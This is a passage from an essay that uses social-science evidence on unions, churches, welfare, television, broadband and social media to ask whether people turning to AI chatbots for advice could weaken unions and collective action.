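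How much each extra contribution achieves also matters. Oliver and colleagues illustrate this with residents who call city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, one call gives a 40% chance of a repair, two give 70% and six give 90%. In a poor area with little political influence, the first 20 calls raise the chance to only 1% and the next 20 to 10%. Another 20 worry city hall and raise it to 90%.

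Suppose a third of the callers in each area drop out because they now take their problems to a chatbot. The middle-class area goes from six callers to four, and its chance of a repair falls from 90% to 85%. The poor area goes from 60 to 40, and its chance falls from 90% to 10%. Losing the same share of callers can have very unequal effects, and on these figures it most harms the people with the least influence. A chatbot that reminded residents to call and made calling easier would help the poor area most, if enough residents used it.

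*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) disputed Olson's claim that large groups are less likely to act. Oliver and Marwell agreed that the claim holds when the cost of providing the benefit rises with the number of people who share it. When the cost hardly changes, they argued, a larger group should do better because it has more resources and is more likely to contain a few people with both a strong interest and the means to act.

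Campaigning for a law on AI testing may cost about the same whether the law protects one million people or 100 million. If so, the campaign could succeed despite an enormous number of free riders, because a large country probably contains a few thousand people who care enough to do most of the work. But organisers still have to find them, and a campaign that depends on so few people could fail if they tire of it or a company hires them.

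Looking back in 2001, Oliver and Marwell concluded that "there are no general principles of collective action". They meant that anyone making a prediction has to specify the kind of action first. A few lawyers can bring a court case about AI, but a national strike needs thousands of people. A fall in union membership might therefore make the strike impossible without affecting the court case.

### Why people contribute anyway

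Olson's theory made joining social movements look irrational, yet his book appeared during one of the great periods of such movements in American history. Experiments also raised doubts about the theory. Marwell let high school students put money into a fund that the experimenters doubled and shared equally among the whole group, including those who had given nothing. The students contributed much more than economists' theories predicted. Of the groups studied, only economics graduate students behaved as Olson would have expected.

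The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, reviewed what many such experiments had found. In a typical design, a player who contributes 10 units to a common fund produces 5 units for every player, herself included. If ten players each start with 10 units and contribute everything, each ends with 50. But a player who keeps her 10 while the other nine contribute ends with 55. Contributing her 10 leaves her 5 units worse off whatever the others do, so selfish players who understand the game should all give nothing and end with the 10 they started with.

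In the first round, real players usually give 40% to 60% of what they have. They give less as the game goes on, and more than 70% give nothing in a round they know is the last. Ostrom explains this by supposing that many people are "conditional cooperators", who contribute as long as they expect enough others to do so. Some are easily disappointed and give less when they see free riders. This disappoints others, and contributions fall until only the most determined still give.

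Communication can prevent the decline. When players can talk face to face, they agree on a joint plan, extract promises and scold people if contributions fall short. They then cooperate at a much higher rate through to the last round, even though nobody can enforce the promises. Sending promises through a computer terminal works much less well, perhaps partly because people find it unpleasant to see and hear that someone is angry with them. Players will also spend their own money to punish those who give little. They keep up moderate contributions for longer when they know the game has many rounds to go.

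Ostrom found similar habits outside the laboratory. Wherever people had managed a shared resource for generations by their own rules, they monitored one another and punished cheating. Her earlier book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how the Swiss village of Törbel limited the number of cows each family could send to the summer pasture. An official counted the cows and could keep half of any fine. In many of the successful cases, penalties rose with repeated offences but started small, so a first fine reminded people of the rule without driving them out.

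A union branch or a congregation often has similar advantages. The same people meet regularly, notice who never helps, and can tease someone who shirks before resorting to shunning. The millions who would benefit from a law on AI mostly never meet and can't tell who has done their share. Ostrom's reply to Olson therefore gives much more reason to expect cooperation in local groups than across a whole public, unless local groups join together.

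It also points to a loss that the inequality leaves out. A conditional cooperator needs to know that others are willing to help, and she often learns this in conversations that started with something else, such as a confusing payslip. If she asks a chatbot about the payslip instead, she may never have that conversation. Personal AI could then weaken cooperation among people who value their union as much as before.

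### Civic skills

Joining in is easier for people who know how to do it. For *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady used a large survey to ask Americans whether they had written letters, helped make decisions at a meeting, chaired a meeting or given a speech. They called these civic skills. People practised them at work, in voluntary organisations and in church, often with no political aim, and those who had practised them took more part in politics. This fits Tocqueville's view that people learn to combine with others through small matters.

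Jobs gave most of this practice to people who were already well educated, while churches spread it more evenly. American manual workers were more likely to get it in a church than in a union, mainly because many more of them belonged to churches. A fall in church membership could therefore reduce political participation even if churches never campaigned. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, so some of the association may exist because confident speakers are more likely to join things.

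If organisations do teach these skills, leaving one raises the cost of taking part in the next campaign. The worker in the earlier example joined with $20.20 to spare when AI had cut *S* to $300 and *c* to $280. If she had instead spent five years outside any organisation and never learned how to run a meeting, the extra time and worry could raise her cost of taking part from $280 to $310. The sum would then be −$9.80, and she would stay out. An AI that drafts her speeches would reduce the cost at once, but it might also give her less practice at persuading people who disagree with her.

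### What to measure

Membership totals can't distinguish between these predictions, since a union may keep its members but lose its campaign budget, or lose only a few members who happen to be its best organisers. Researchers would need to track measures such as membership, campaign budgets and the loss of organisers in the same organisations, before and after their members began to use AI heavily.

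| What to measure | Evidence that AI weakens collective action | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Value of members' services over the best outside help (*S*) and cost of taking part (*c*) | *S* falls further than *c* | *c* falls at least as far as *S* |
| Money left for campaigns after paying for services | Falls even where membership holds | Holds because AI makes services cheaper to provide |
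| Who leaves | Officers, regular speakers and people who act early | People who used the advice service and little else |
| Contact between members | Fewer conversations and shared complaints | AI saves time that members spend meeting one another |
| Civic skills | Fewer people chair meetings or speak at them | More first-time speakers and organisers |

A union could separate the effects of *S* and *c* with an experiment. It might give every member of some randomly chosen branches a very good AI adviser for personal use, which would mainly reduce *S*. In another random set of branches, it could give the organisers an AI tool that made meetings and paperwork easier, which would mainly reduce *c*. The remaining branches would get neither. Because many members already use ordinary chatbots, the experiment would measure only the effect of better AI. It would also have to run for several years,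 because a member who decides to leave may wait until her next renewal, and her absence may not affect her branch until it calls a strike.

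## Since the 1990s: tests of what happens when needs are met elsewhere

Finland has come close to running such an experiment, with unemployment insurance instead of advice. Until 1992, Finnish workers who wanted good unemployment insurance in practice had to join a union. Then a new fund offered them the same insurance without union membership, for much less money. Researchers have studied the effect on unions ever since.

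Finland had a Ghent system, in which unions run unemployment insurance funds, the state subsidises them, and workers choose whether to join. Fund members who lose their jobs receive a benefit linked to their old wage, usually more than half of it, while non-members get a basic allowance, which averaged €703 a month in 2016. The law let people join a union's fund without joining the union, but Eurofound's *Independent unemployment insurance fund 'undermining unions'* (2005) reports that in practice fund and union membership went together, and that several surveys found insurance to be one of the main reasons for belonging to a union. *New trajectories of unionization in the Nordic Ghent countries* (Høgedahl and Kongshøj, 2017) cites an estimate that union density fell 27 percentage points less in Ghent countries than elsewhere between 1980 and 2010.

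### Finland's independent fund

The new fund, YTK, opened during a severe recession. The government approved it, arguing that temporary workers and others who had trouble joining a union should still be able to insure themselves. Many employers also supported it. YTK pays benefits on the same terms as the union funds. In 2017 it charged €118 a year, while most unions charged between 1% and 2% of a member's earnings (Shin and Böckerman, 2019, *Precarious workers' choices about unemployment insurance membership after the Ghent system reform*).

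A shop assistant earning €30,000 would have paid €450 a year to Service Union United, which charged 1.5% of pay. The union therefore had to convince her that everything else it did was worth an extra €332 a year, even though she would get the wages it negotiated whether or not she joined.

Union density fell by more than 10 percentage points in less than ten years. Böckerman and Uusitalo, in *Union Membership and the Erosion of the Ghent System*, used data on individual workers from the 1990s and found that changes in the workforce and the labour market explained about a quarter of the fall. They concluded that the YTK fund was the main reason for the rest. Høgedahl and Kongshøj attributed about 75% of an 11-point fall between 1993 and 2002 to the fund.

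Those two shares add up to the whole fall, so the fund's share may include other things that changed in the same years. Bergholm and Sippola (2022), in *The Restructuring of Finnish Trade Unions*, agree that YTK was the main cause but add that employers had been taking a harder line since 1991. Later generations were also more interested in what a union did for them, whereas many Finns in the 1970s had seen theirs as part of a movement. Böckerman and Uusitalo found that the fall in density came from people born after the early 1960s, who were less inclined to join than older workers had been. The fund probably had its greatest effect on people choosing for the first time, who had no history of paying dues and no friends in the branch to tie them to a union.

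About half of the people who joined YTK in the 1990s came directly from a union, but others left YTK for a union, and Eurofound reports that total union membership stayed roughly the same throughout the decade. The number of people in work grew over the same period, and much of YTK's growth came from new jobs, especially in private services.

The effect also took years to appear. In 1996, four years after YTK opened, its members made up 3.4% of the labour force. The three union confederations together had 83.7%, almost exactly the same as in 1993, so the fund still looked harmless from the membership totals. In one survey of employees, density recovered from 79% in 2000 to 83% in 2001, when the end of the technology boom made unemployment more worrying. By 2017, density had fallen to about 60%. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, is now about as old as YTK was in 1996.

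The best evidence that people were replacing unions with another supplier of unemployment insurance comes from Shin and Böckerman, who used survey data on Finnish employees from 2000 to 2012. About 85% of employees had unemployment insurance throughout. The share who got it through YTK rather than a union rose from about 7% in 2000 to 17.3% in 2011, while union density fell from about 75% to below 70%.

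Evidence from Finland gives mixed support to Hirschman's fear that the most capable members leave first. In 2000 the YTK fund's members were mostly young people in private services who earned considerably more than average but tended not to have degrees. Unions for highly educated professionals grew, partly because the number of such jobs grew. The fund also attracted more men than women, and by 2020, 24% of male employees and 15% of female employees chose insurance outside a union. Part-time workers, whom the government might have expected to benefit, were more likely than full-time workers to have no insurance.

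In 2006 YTK began to offer legal aid and other individual services for a higher fee, which made its services more like what a chatbot now offers. Høgedahl and Kongshøj say this strengthened its position as an alternative to a union. But the fund gained about 20,000 members a year up to 2004 and only about 11,000 a year over the next decade, so the new services did not produce an obvious surge in membership.

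Finnish unions lost much less influence over contracts than one would expect from their membership figures. Since the 1970s, national agreements on pay and conditions have also bound employers outside the employers' associations. More workers now benefit from these agreements without paying dues, but Bergholm and Sippola report that the agreements' coverage has not shrunk. The unions have become more defensive, but YTK can explain only part of that, because the number of strikes had already fallen dramatically in the early 1990s, when the fund had hardly any members. In 2020, employers in the forest industry abandoned national agreements and began bargaining company by company. The unions they faced had by then been weakening for 25 years.

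### Sweden, Denmark and Norway

Sweden got an independent fund in 1998, but it never became nearly as popular as YTK. A reform in 2007 hurt Swedish unions more. It raised what workers paid for insurance by about a third on average, and by up to 59% in funds with high unemployment, and it abolished tax relief on both fund fees and union dues. Fund membership fell sharply between 2006 and 2009. Many of those who left went without insurance, and most did not join the independent fund, which still had only 5.7% of all fund members in 2016.

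As state benefits became less generous, Swedish unions negotiated extra insurance on top of them, which covered about 40% of the labour force by 2014. The independent fund didn't offer this extra cover, and Høgedahl and Kongshøj suggest that this is one reason it did badly despite being cheaper.

Denmark's experience is closer to what AI might do to unions. In 2002 a new law let every insurance fund recruit from any occupation. Alternative unions, which rarely sign collective agreements, could then sell insurance and individual services together to workers in any occupation for much less than established unions charged. In effect, they offered individual help without the cost of bargaining for everyone. Their funds grew to 13.7% of all fund members. A later government encouraged switching by capping tax relief on union dues at a level that covered the full dues of a cheaper union but not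 those of an established one. In surveys, most people who switched said they did so to save money.

Norway replaced its voluntary insurance with a compulsory system in 1938, so its unions have long been unable to attract members by offering unemployment insurance. A smaller share of workers belong to unions in Norway than in the Ghent countries, but that share stayed at about 55% for 15 years while it fell in neighbouring countries. Unions can evidently do without this benefit, but losing it is harder for them because some of their members joined to get it.

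Bandau argues in *Storming Labor's Last Strongholds* that these losses owe more to right-wing governments than to the decline of industry. Union members vote for the left more often than other workers do, and market-liberal parties also oppose strong unions on principle, so right-wing governments had reasons to make insurance more expensive or separate it from membership. Høgedahl and Kongshøj also note that economic changes poorly explain the differences between the countries, but they are more cautious about causes because their data cannot isolate the effect of each reform. If Bandau is right, unions lost members because politicians made it easier for others to compete with them, whereas a chatbot can compete with a union's advice service without any change in the law.

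### Churches, credit and lodges

In the 1930s the United States government took over much of what churches had been doing for the poor. American churches spent over $150 million in 1926 on purposes other than their own upkeep, much more than state and city governments spent on charity. Their charitable spending then fell steeply as the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and public works, expanded. The Depression could have caused both changes, since poorer members give less and poorer states need more relief.

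Gruber and Hungerman (2005), in *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*, separated the two by using differences in relief spending that had political causes. They collected yearly accounts from six large Protestant denominations. Some states received more relief because their congressmen had served for a long time on the committee that controlled spending, and they compared these states with others. For example, after the Texan who chaired the committee died unexpectedly in 1937, relief spending in Texas fell by 15% the next year, against an average of 2.5% in other states. The reason for the larger fall was unconnected with how poor Texans were.

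Each extra dollar of relief reduced church charity by about three cents. Because churches had been spending less than a tenth of what the New Deal would spend, this amounted to about 30% of their charity and accounts for nearly all of the fall between 1933 and 1939. Church charity had held fairly steady from 1929 to 1932, the worst years of the Depression, and dropped suddenly when federal relief began. A second comparison, between states that could easily borrow to match federal money and states that couldn't, gave a larger effect of about six cents per dollar.

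Churches seem to have kept their members when New Deal relief replaced their charity work. The government's religious census shows total church membership rising between 1926 and 1936, even though the 1936 count was less complete. People mainly went to church to worship, which the New Deal did not offer. Many members had also given to church charity without ever receiving it, so relief replaced something they did for others, and they may have lost some practice in organising.

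Even the loss of charity varied between communities. Hungerman studied how United Methodist churches responded in 1991, when the government expanded a federal benefit to comply with a Supreme Court ruling. Churches in racially similar communities cut their charitable spending, but there was little sign of a cut in diverse communities.

In Indonesia, members themselves needed help during the financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, when the price of food more than doubled. Households that grew rice were partly protected because they could sell it for more, but government employees suffered badly because their salaries were fixed. *Club Goods and Group Identity* (Chen, 2008) used this difference to test, in a survey of 8,140 households, whether hardship made people more religious.

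Each one-dollar fall in a household's monthly non-food spending per person made it about 2% more likely to increase its attendance at communal Koran study, so the average fall of $4.70 made it about 9% more likely. Economic hardship did not increase participation in sports clubs, burial societies or rotating savings clubs. Chen argues that the study groups worked as insurance, with neighbours helping people who took part and shaming those who stopped coming once they were doing well. Households that increased their attendance were half as likely to need alms or credit three months later, while those that never attended were only 5% less likely.

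Where villagers could borrow from a bank or a microfinance institution, hardship had about 80% less effect on attendance. This is the strongest evidence outside the Ghent countries that another supplier can weaken a group's attraction. But it concerns people who might have become more active, and does not show that existing members left. Lenders also choose where to open, which Chen tried to allow for by controlling for shops and towns. This left the estimate about the same size but made it less precise.

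Historians disagree about whether government insurance ended the American lodges' mutual aid in a similar way. Beito puts much of the blame on the growth of state provision. But Herbert Emery and George Emery, in their history of the Odd Fellows, *A Young Man's Benefit* (1999), say the order's sickness insurance was declining before 1930. Older members with savings could get through an illness without it, and fewer young men were joining. This timing makes it hard to blame the New Deal, since the Social Security Act did not pass until 1935 and did not provide sick pay. By then employers had been buying group insurance for their staff for two decades.

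In Britain the state first worked through the friendly societies. A 1911 law made health insurance compulsory for most workers but let them choose an approved society to administer it. Commercial insurers also set up approved societies, which competed with the lodges. In 1948 the state took over administration entirely. Whether the insurers or the state did the lodges more damage, both provided insurance without needing members to attend meetings. This supports the idea of substitution, but it doesn't show how many members stayed away for other reasons.

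### Generous welfare states and a guaranteed income

Van Oorschot and Arts (2005), in *The social capital of European welfare states*, found little evidence that people in countries with generous welfare states trust each other less and join fewer groups, as they should if substitution were a general law. They used eight measures of social capital from a survey of 23 European countries in 1999 and 2000. They found no evidence of substitution when comparing countries, and the only evidence when comparing individuals was that people in some kinds of welfare state seemed less trustworthy. Most of their other results pointed the opposite way.

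Some narrower studies do find that the state displaces voluntary work. *Crowding out and in* (Norton, 2011) describes research by Isabelle Stadelmann-Steffen in which people volunteered less on matters such as health, poverty and housing where governments spent more on welfare. Yet van Oorschot and Arts cite another comparison, also of 23 countries, in which volunteering of all kinds was more common where social spending was higher. Both findings could be true if the state replaces the voluntary work most similar to its own and leaves people with more time and money for choirs and sports clubs. *European feelings of deprivation amidst the financial crisis* (Reeskens and van Oorschot, 2014) reports a similar pattern in private life, where people in generous welfare states asked friends and relatives for less help because they were less often in need.

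Comparisons between countries cannot settle the question, because the Scandinavian countries are also richer, more equal and more Protestant than the rest of Europe. Strong unions also campaigned for generous welfare states, so the spending may partly be a result of people organising.

An American experiment avoids these problems by choosing recipients at random. A non-profit gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, by David Broockman and colleagues, reports that the money had no effect on political participation or engagement. The results also rule out an effect on turnout as large as the usual gap between richer and poorer voters would suggest.

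At least over three years, the recipients neither withdrew from politics, as Tocqueville might have feared, nor became more active, as they might have if poverty had been holding them back. In interviews, people who had become more involved often gave reasons unrelated to the money. One recipient volunteered at a health clinic and made a friend there who took her to political events, which she had never expected to attend. Her story suggests that a monthly payment can leave people's opportunities to meet one another unchanged.

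Other studies suggest that financial security may increase participation. Turnout rose among unemployed people who received an unconditional income in a Finnish trial from 2017 to 2019, according to PoliSciData's *Finland's Basic Income Raised Voter Turnout, Especially Among Marginal Voters*. In the United States, *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that unconditional payments to poorer families made their children more likely to vote as adults. But voting takes much less effort than serving on a union committee, and people can do it every few years without joining an organization.

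### What weaker unions did to politics

American right-to-work laws show what can happen to politics when unions lose money and members. These laws ban contracts that require every worker covered by a union agreement to pay towards it, so workers can benefit from the agreement without paying. Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018), in *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, compared neighbouring counties between 1980 and 2016 across state borders where only one state had such a law. Neighbouring counties tend to have similar employers and voters, so comparing them is fairer than comparing whole states.

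After a law passed, turnout was 2 percentage points lower in the counties it covered. The Democratic share of the presidential vote fell by 3.5 points, and Democrats also did worse in elections for Congress and for governor. Unions gave less money to Democratic candidates, and fewer likely Democratic voters were contacted about voting. Fewer working-class candidates reached state legislatures and Congress, and state policy became more conservative.

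A state that passes such a law may already be moving to the right, and comparing counties across a border does not fully remove that problem, since each county still has its own state's politics. But the fall in contacts with voters is a plausible reason for the lower turnout. Unions pay staff and organise volunteers to knock on doors, which also benefits non-members who agree with them. If members left because of AI instead, unions would lose the same dues.

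A country's laws heavily affect how much political influence unions lose when their membership falls. The share of Finnish workers in unions fell by about a quarter, but union agreements still covered as many workers. American unions lack this protection because their contracts usually cover only workplaces where the union has won recognition. If AI reduced union membership, it would therefore probably weaken workers' control over AI sooner in the United States than in Finland.

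### How far insurance and cash resemble AI help

YTK was an unusually strong competitor because it sold the benefit that many people had joined a union to get, for about a quarter of what the shop assistant would have paid her union. Even so, on the estimate above, it reduced union density by less than one percentage point a year. AI advice is harder to judge than an insurance benefit, and a worker may not discover that it was bad until she has lost her case. Unless AI advice becomes much more reliable than a union representative, there is little reason to expect members to leave faster than Finns did.

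AI is easier for a worker to adopt than YTK was. Joining the fund took a decision and a yearly payment, but she may already use a chatbot for recipes and homework, and can ask it about her payslip without deciding anything about her union. Many unions won't take on a problem that began before the person joined, so people pay dues through quiet years in case they need help later. A chatbot will answer on the day the trouble starts, so for someone who belongs to a union only as a precaution, AI advice is more like YTK's insurance than it first appears.

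The Finnish figures may also leave out the more important loss, that of the conversations in which union representatives learn about shared complaints. YTK took dues from the unions but few of these conversations, because an insurance fund collects fees and pays benefits, and its members seldom need to meet. AI could replace the conversations themselves, so that representatives hear less and less about what is wrong at work while membership figures stay almost unchanged.

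Giving people cash is a poor test of the effects of AI help, because cash doesn't replace any particular service that an organisation gives its members. The American experiment is good evidence against the broad fear that comfortable people lose interest in politics, but we can learn little from it about a carer who stops calling her union because a chatbot has answered her question.

The organisations most at risk are those that people join mainly for one service they could get more cheaply elsewhere, and that have little else to keep members attached. Unions face this risk with, for example, new employees in private services who have few colleagues nearby and no family tradition of union membership. Congregations look safer, since American churches gave up much of their charity without emptying. A union can keep members by offering help that no chatbot can give alone, as Swedish unions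 did when they bargained for extra insurance. The hardest member for a union to keep is one whose workplace already has a good contract, because she stays protected if she leaves the union and can now take her questions elsewhere.

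## 1995 to 2022: television, broadband, social media and civic life

Finland's YTK fund competed with unions by selling the same insurance for less. Television competed with unions and lodges for people's evenings, though it offered nothing that they had offered. Robert Putnam, a Harvard political scientist, made the best-known case that this mattered in a 1995 article and then a book, *Bowling Alone* (2000). He observed that more Americans were bowling than ever, but far fewer bowled in leagues, where they would have met the same people every week.

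In The American Prospect, Putnam reported that membership of parent-teacher associations, the Elks, labour unions and other groups had fallen by roughly 25% to 50% over two or three decades. Americans who kept daily activity diaries spent about half as much time on clubs and organisations in 1985 as in 1965. For the book, he also looked at informal contact. He told CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts magazine, that attendance at meetings about local affairs was down about 40% and card playing about 60%. The drop in card playing struck him more, because people talk about their lives while they play.

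Putnam tested each possible cause of the decline in civic activity by looking at people it could not have affected. Unmarried men had no family duties and worked no longer hours in the 1990s than in the 1970s, but their civic activity had fallen as much as everyone else's. He therefore attributed only about 10% of the decline to pressures of time and money, including those on two-career couples. He attributed another 10% to suburban sprawl, 25% to television and other electronic entertainment, and 50% to the replacement of one generation by the next. The last two overlapped by 10 to 15 percentage points, because the Americans who came of age in the Depression and the Second World War joined groups all their lives and were also the last to grow up without television. The remaining 15% to 20% was unexplained.

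These are rough judgements based on correlations. But if Putnam was right about generations, a new technology may barely change the habits of people who already belong to organizations, and its full effect may appear only when those who grew up with it replace them. The fall in Finnish union density, which came from younger workers, fits this pattern.

Critics replied that Americans had taken up other group activities. Samuelson (1995), in *The "Bowling alone" Phenomenon is Bunk*, pointed to the growing number of softball players, and others pointed to youth soccer. A reply in The American Prospect cited surveys by Verba, Schlozman and Brady, in which the share of Americans who had worked with others on a local problem rose from 30% in 1967 to 34% in 1987. Putnam said he had looked for such evidence while writing the book and found the decline broader than he first thought. He was still making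 the case in 2025, when he linked the loss of social connection to the rise of populist leaders and to young people's anxiety (Fortune, 2025). Membership records alone cannot prove those links.

Some groups that grew were of a new kind. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and the American Association of Retired Persons gained many members, most of whom did little more than pay dues and perhaps read a newsletter. Such a group can pay lobbyists to support a law on AI, but it cannot call a strike, and its members get little practice in running meetings.

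### Television in Javanese villages

A correlation between watching television and staying at home cannot show that television keeps people in, because less sociable people may watch more of it. To avoid this problem, Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, surveyed more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains block signals to some villages but not to others nearby. With each extra channel a village could receive, people spent about seven more minutes a day watching television and seven more listening to the radio, whose signals the same mountains block.

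Each extra channel was associated with about 7% fewer social groups, or about 12 fewer in the average village, which had 179. Attendance at group meetings was about 11% lower according to hamlet heads, though villagers' own answers showed a smaller and less certain drop. People did not make up for this by visiting friends more. The share who said they trusted others was also about 4 percentage points lower, which time lost to television does not explain on its own. Olken also checked the result by following the spread of private television across rural Indonesia after 1993. Each new channel reduced the chance that a person had taken part in any group in the past three months by 2.4 percentage points.

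The losses varied widely by type of group. Neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer work on village repairs declined most. Savings clubs, in which members pay into a pot and take turns collecting it, fell by about 14% per channel. Religious groups, mostly for Koran study, showed no clear loss. Chen found that Indonesians joined these religious groups for help during the financial crisis, though savings clubs were also useful and still shrank.

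Olken could also test whether the loss did any harm, because every village he studied was building a road with public money and had to discuss it at open meetings. In villages with better reception, fewer people came to the meetings, but just as many spoke, they were just as likely to raise problems with corruption, and the builders stole no more than elsewhere. Most of those who stayed at home would probably have only listened. This is roughly what we would expect from Oliver and Marwell's theory of critical mass for a task that a few people can do, such as checking a road builder's accounts. A strike would be a harder test because it needs many people.

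### Broadband in Britain, Germany and Italy

British homes got broadband through copper telephone wires laid out in the 1930s, and the signal weakens along the wire. When broadband spread quickly from about 2005, homes closer to their local telephone exchange therefore got faster internet. Nobody had cared about that distance before. *Broadband Internet and social capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) used surveys that followed the same people between 1997 and 2017. Living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange made people 4.7% less likely to take part in any civic organisation. Before broadband arrived, distance had made no difference to participation.

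Participation fell by 19% in political parties, about 10% in voluntary service groups and 3.6% in trade unions, though the evidence for unions is weaker. The percentage fall was larger for parties than for unions partly because parties had fewer members to begin with. Under 3% of people belonged to a party and about 15% to a union, so each lost five or six people per thousand of the population. The researchers detected no fall in participation in professional associations. They suggest that unions and professional bodies held up because they serve their members' own interests, and that professional activity mostly happens at work and does not compete with an evening online. Broadband had no detectable effect on how often people met friends, talked to neighbours or trusted others.

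Each kilometre closer to the exchange made people only half a percentage point more likely to report having broadband, but 0.7 points less likely to belong to an organisation. The rise in reported broadband is therefore too small to explain the fall in membership, even if everyone who got broadband had quit every group. Faster connections may also have changed how people who already had broadband spent their time, and many respondents did not know what kind of connection they had, which could account for the mismatch. Still, the study is better evidence that something changed near the exchanges than of how much broadband changed any one person.

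*Surfing Alone?*, by Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, found no such harm in Germany. After reunification the state telephone company gave about 11% of East German households a new fibre network, then the most modern available. The network was incompatible with the technology that later brought broadband to the rest of the country, so those households had to wait years for it. Their neighbours with ordinary copper wires got broadband sooner but did not become less active in civic life. On an index combining outings, socialising, volunteering and politics, broadband had a positive effect. The estimates for individuals are imprecise, but those for voter turnout are precise enough to rule out even a small fall. The study also followed people across Germany from 2001 to 2008, and those who got broadband volunteered slightly more than before. Deutsche Telekom, which sells broadband, paid for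 part of the research.

Geraci and colleagues think Britain and Germany differed because people used the internet differently. In 2005 Britons were more likely to use it for shopping and games, while Germans were more likely to use it to follow public affairs and keep in touch with others. Germans also began with more active civic lives. This explanation is plausible, but the two countries differ in many other ways. The German study also did not measure union membership, so it cannot confirm or contradict the British result that matters most here.

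Italy shows that broadband's effect on turnout can change direction within one country. *Politics 2.0* (Campante, Durante and Sobbrio, 2018) compared municipalities where the old telephone network made broadband cheap or expensive to supply. Up to 2008, broadband substantially reduced turnout in parliamentary elections. Over the same period, it was also associated with more local protest groups that organised online, many of them followers of the comedian Beppe Grillo's blog. These groups then formed the Five Star Movement, which won more votes than any other party in the 2013 election, according to VoxEU's *Politics 2.0*. The fall in turnout essentially reversed, which Campante and colleagues describe, in Hirschman's terms, as "exit" turning back into "voice".

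Some Italians who stopped voting as broadband spread had given up on the existing parties and were waiting for one they liked. Anyone who measured only turnout in 2008 would have concluded that broadband was making them give up on politics altogether. The recovery depended on people building an organisation that could stand candidates, and the technology did not guarantee that they would.

### Networks around each person

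Barry Wellman, whose work on the internet Brandtzaeg extends to AI, thought that people who mourned the decline of clubs were looking for community in the wrong place. In the newer arrangement, which he called networked individualism, each person has her own network of contacts, different from her husband's or her neighbour's, and turns to different parts of it for different needs. She might ask a cousin abroad about money, a former colleague about jobs and an online forum about her illness, and none of them need know the others. In Wellman's account, people once visited door to door, then cars and telephones linked households across a city, and later mobile phones linked individuals wherever they were.

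This gives her more choice and frees her from neighbours she dislikes, but she has to keep up every tie herself, and no group notices when she is missing. It also makes collective action harder, because her contacts have little in common except her. They may all help her, but they don't share an employer or a landlord to bargain with.

Wellman thought the internet need not weaken ties between neighbours. In the late 1990s he and Keith Hampton studied a new suburb of Toronto with about a hundred homes, where some residents got a fast connection and a neighbourhood email list, and others did not because the installers never reached them. In *Neighboring in Netville* (2003), they reported that the connected residents knew about 25 neighbours by name and the others about eight. Connected residents also used the list to organise against the developer over faults in their houses. However, the study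 covered only one small suburb full of newcomers, who had reason to get to know each other and shared complaints about the same developer.

Later social networks connected people to those they already knew, and to much else. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, which the users spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone.

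People who gave up Facebook for the experiment knew less about the news than the comparison group, by 0.19 standard deviations, and their views on policy were less polarised, by 0.16 standard deviations. Both effects are modest. If news knowledge scores follow a bell curve, the first is equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 42nd. The experiment found no detectable effect on turnout. Because the participants' friends stayed on Facebook, the results offer little evidence about what would happen if a whole town left.

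### Protest without organisation

Social networks did make it easier to gather people for a protest. Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, a Russian network similar to Facebook that Pavel Durov founded in 2006 while he was connected with St Petersburg State University. Its first users were students there, who invited their friends at home, so VK spread earlier in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years. They compared these cities with others that had sent students slightly earlier or later. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020) reports that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest against election fraud in December 2011 by 4.6%, and the number of protesters by 19%.

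VK might have increased protest by spreading news of the fraud or by helping people plan. Enikolopov and colleagues think planning is the more likely explanation, because there were fewer protests in cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook. Both networks carried the news, but a person on one could not easily arrange to meet people on the other. VK did not turn its users against the government in general, and if anything increased their support for it.

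Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found a similar role for mobile phones across Africa between 1998 and 2012. Frequent lightning damages phone masts, so coverage spread more slowly in stormy areas. This let them separate the effect of phones from that of wealth or city life. In *Liberation Technology* (2020) they report that phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. Phones helped people who already had a reason to protest find each other.

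Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who had observed many such protests, argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that this ease has a drawback. In Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, activists copied tens of thousands of leaflets overnight to announce a boycott of the segregated buses. They then ran a car pool of about 300 vehicles for more than a year. Through this tedious work, they learned whom they could rely on and how to settle arguments. A movement that gathers a crowd through Twitter in a few days skips this practice. Its crowd may be as large as one that took six months to organise, but the government has less reason to fear what it will do next.

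Her main example is Gezi Park in Istanbul, which thousands of people occupied in 2013 to stop the government from building on it. They ran a kitchen, a library and a clinic with hardly any formal organisation. But when the government offered to wait for a court ruling and hold a referendum, nobody had clear authority to answer. Protesters debated the offer in groups around the park, but they still had no agreed way to reach a decision when the police cleared the park. The park survived, but the movement did not become a lasting political force.

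Tufekci acknowledges that many protesters distrusted leaders and wanted none, and that this attitude is older than social media. People who meet online can also build a party if they choose to, as the Five Star Movement did. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that well over half of large nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s but only about a third did after 2010, which is consistent with Tufekci's argument. Governments also became better at dividing and watching their opponents over the same period, so the figures can't show how much social media contributed to the decline.

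### What carries over to AI

The simplest way AI could weaken civic life is by taking up time that people would otherwise spend on it. The evidence on television applies most directly to chatbots that people use for company or entertainment. Other uses, such as having AI write a report, save time, but the Facebook experiment suggests that people would spend only part of that time with each other. Putnam's explanation of television's appeal, that "you don't have to coordinate with anybody else", applies to both kinds of use.

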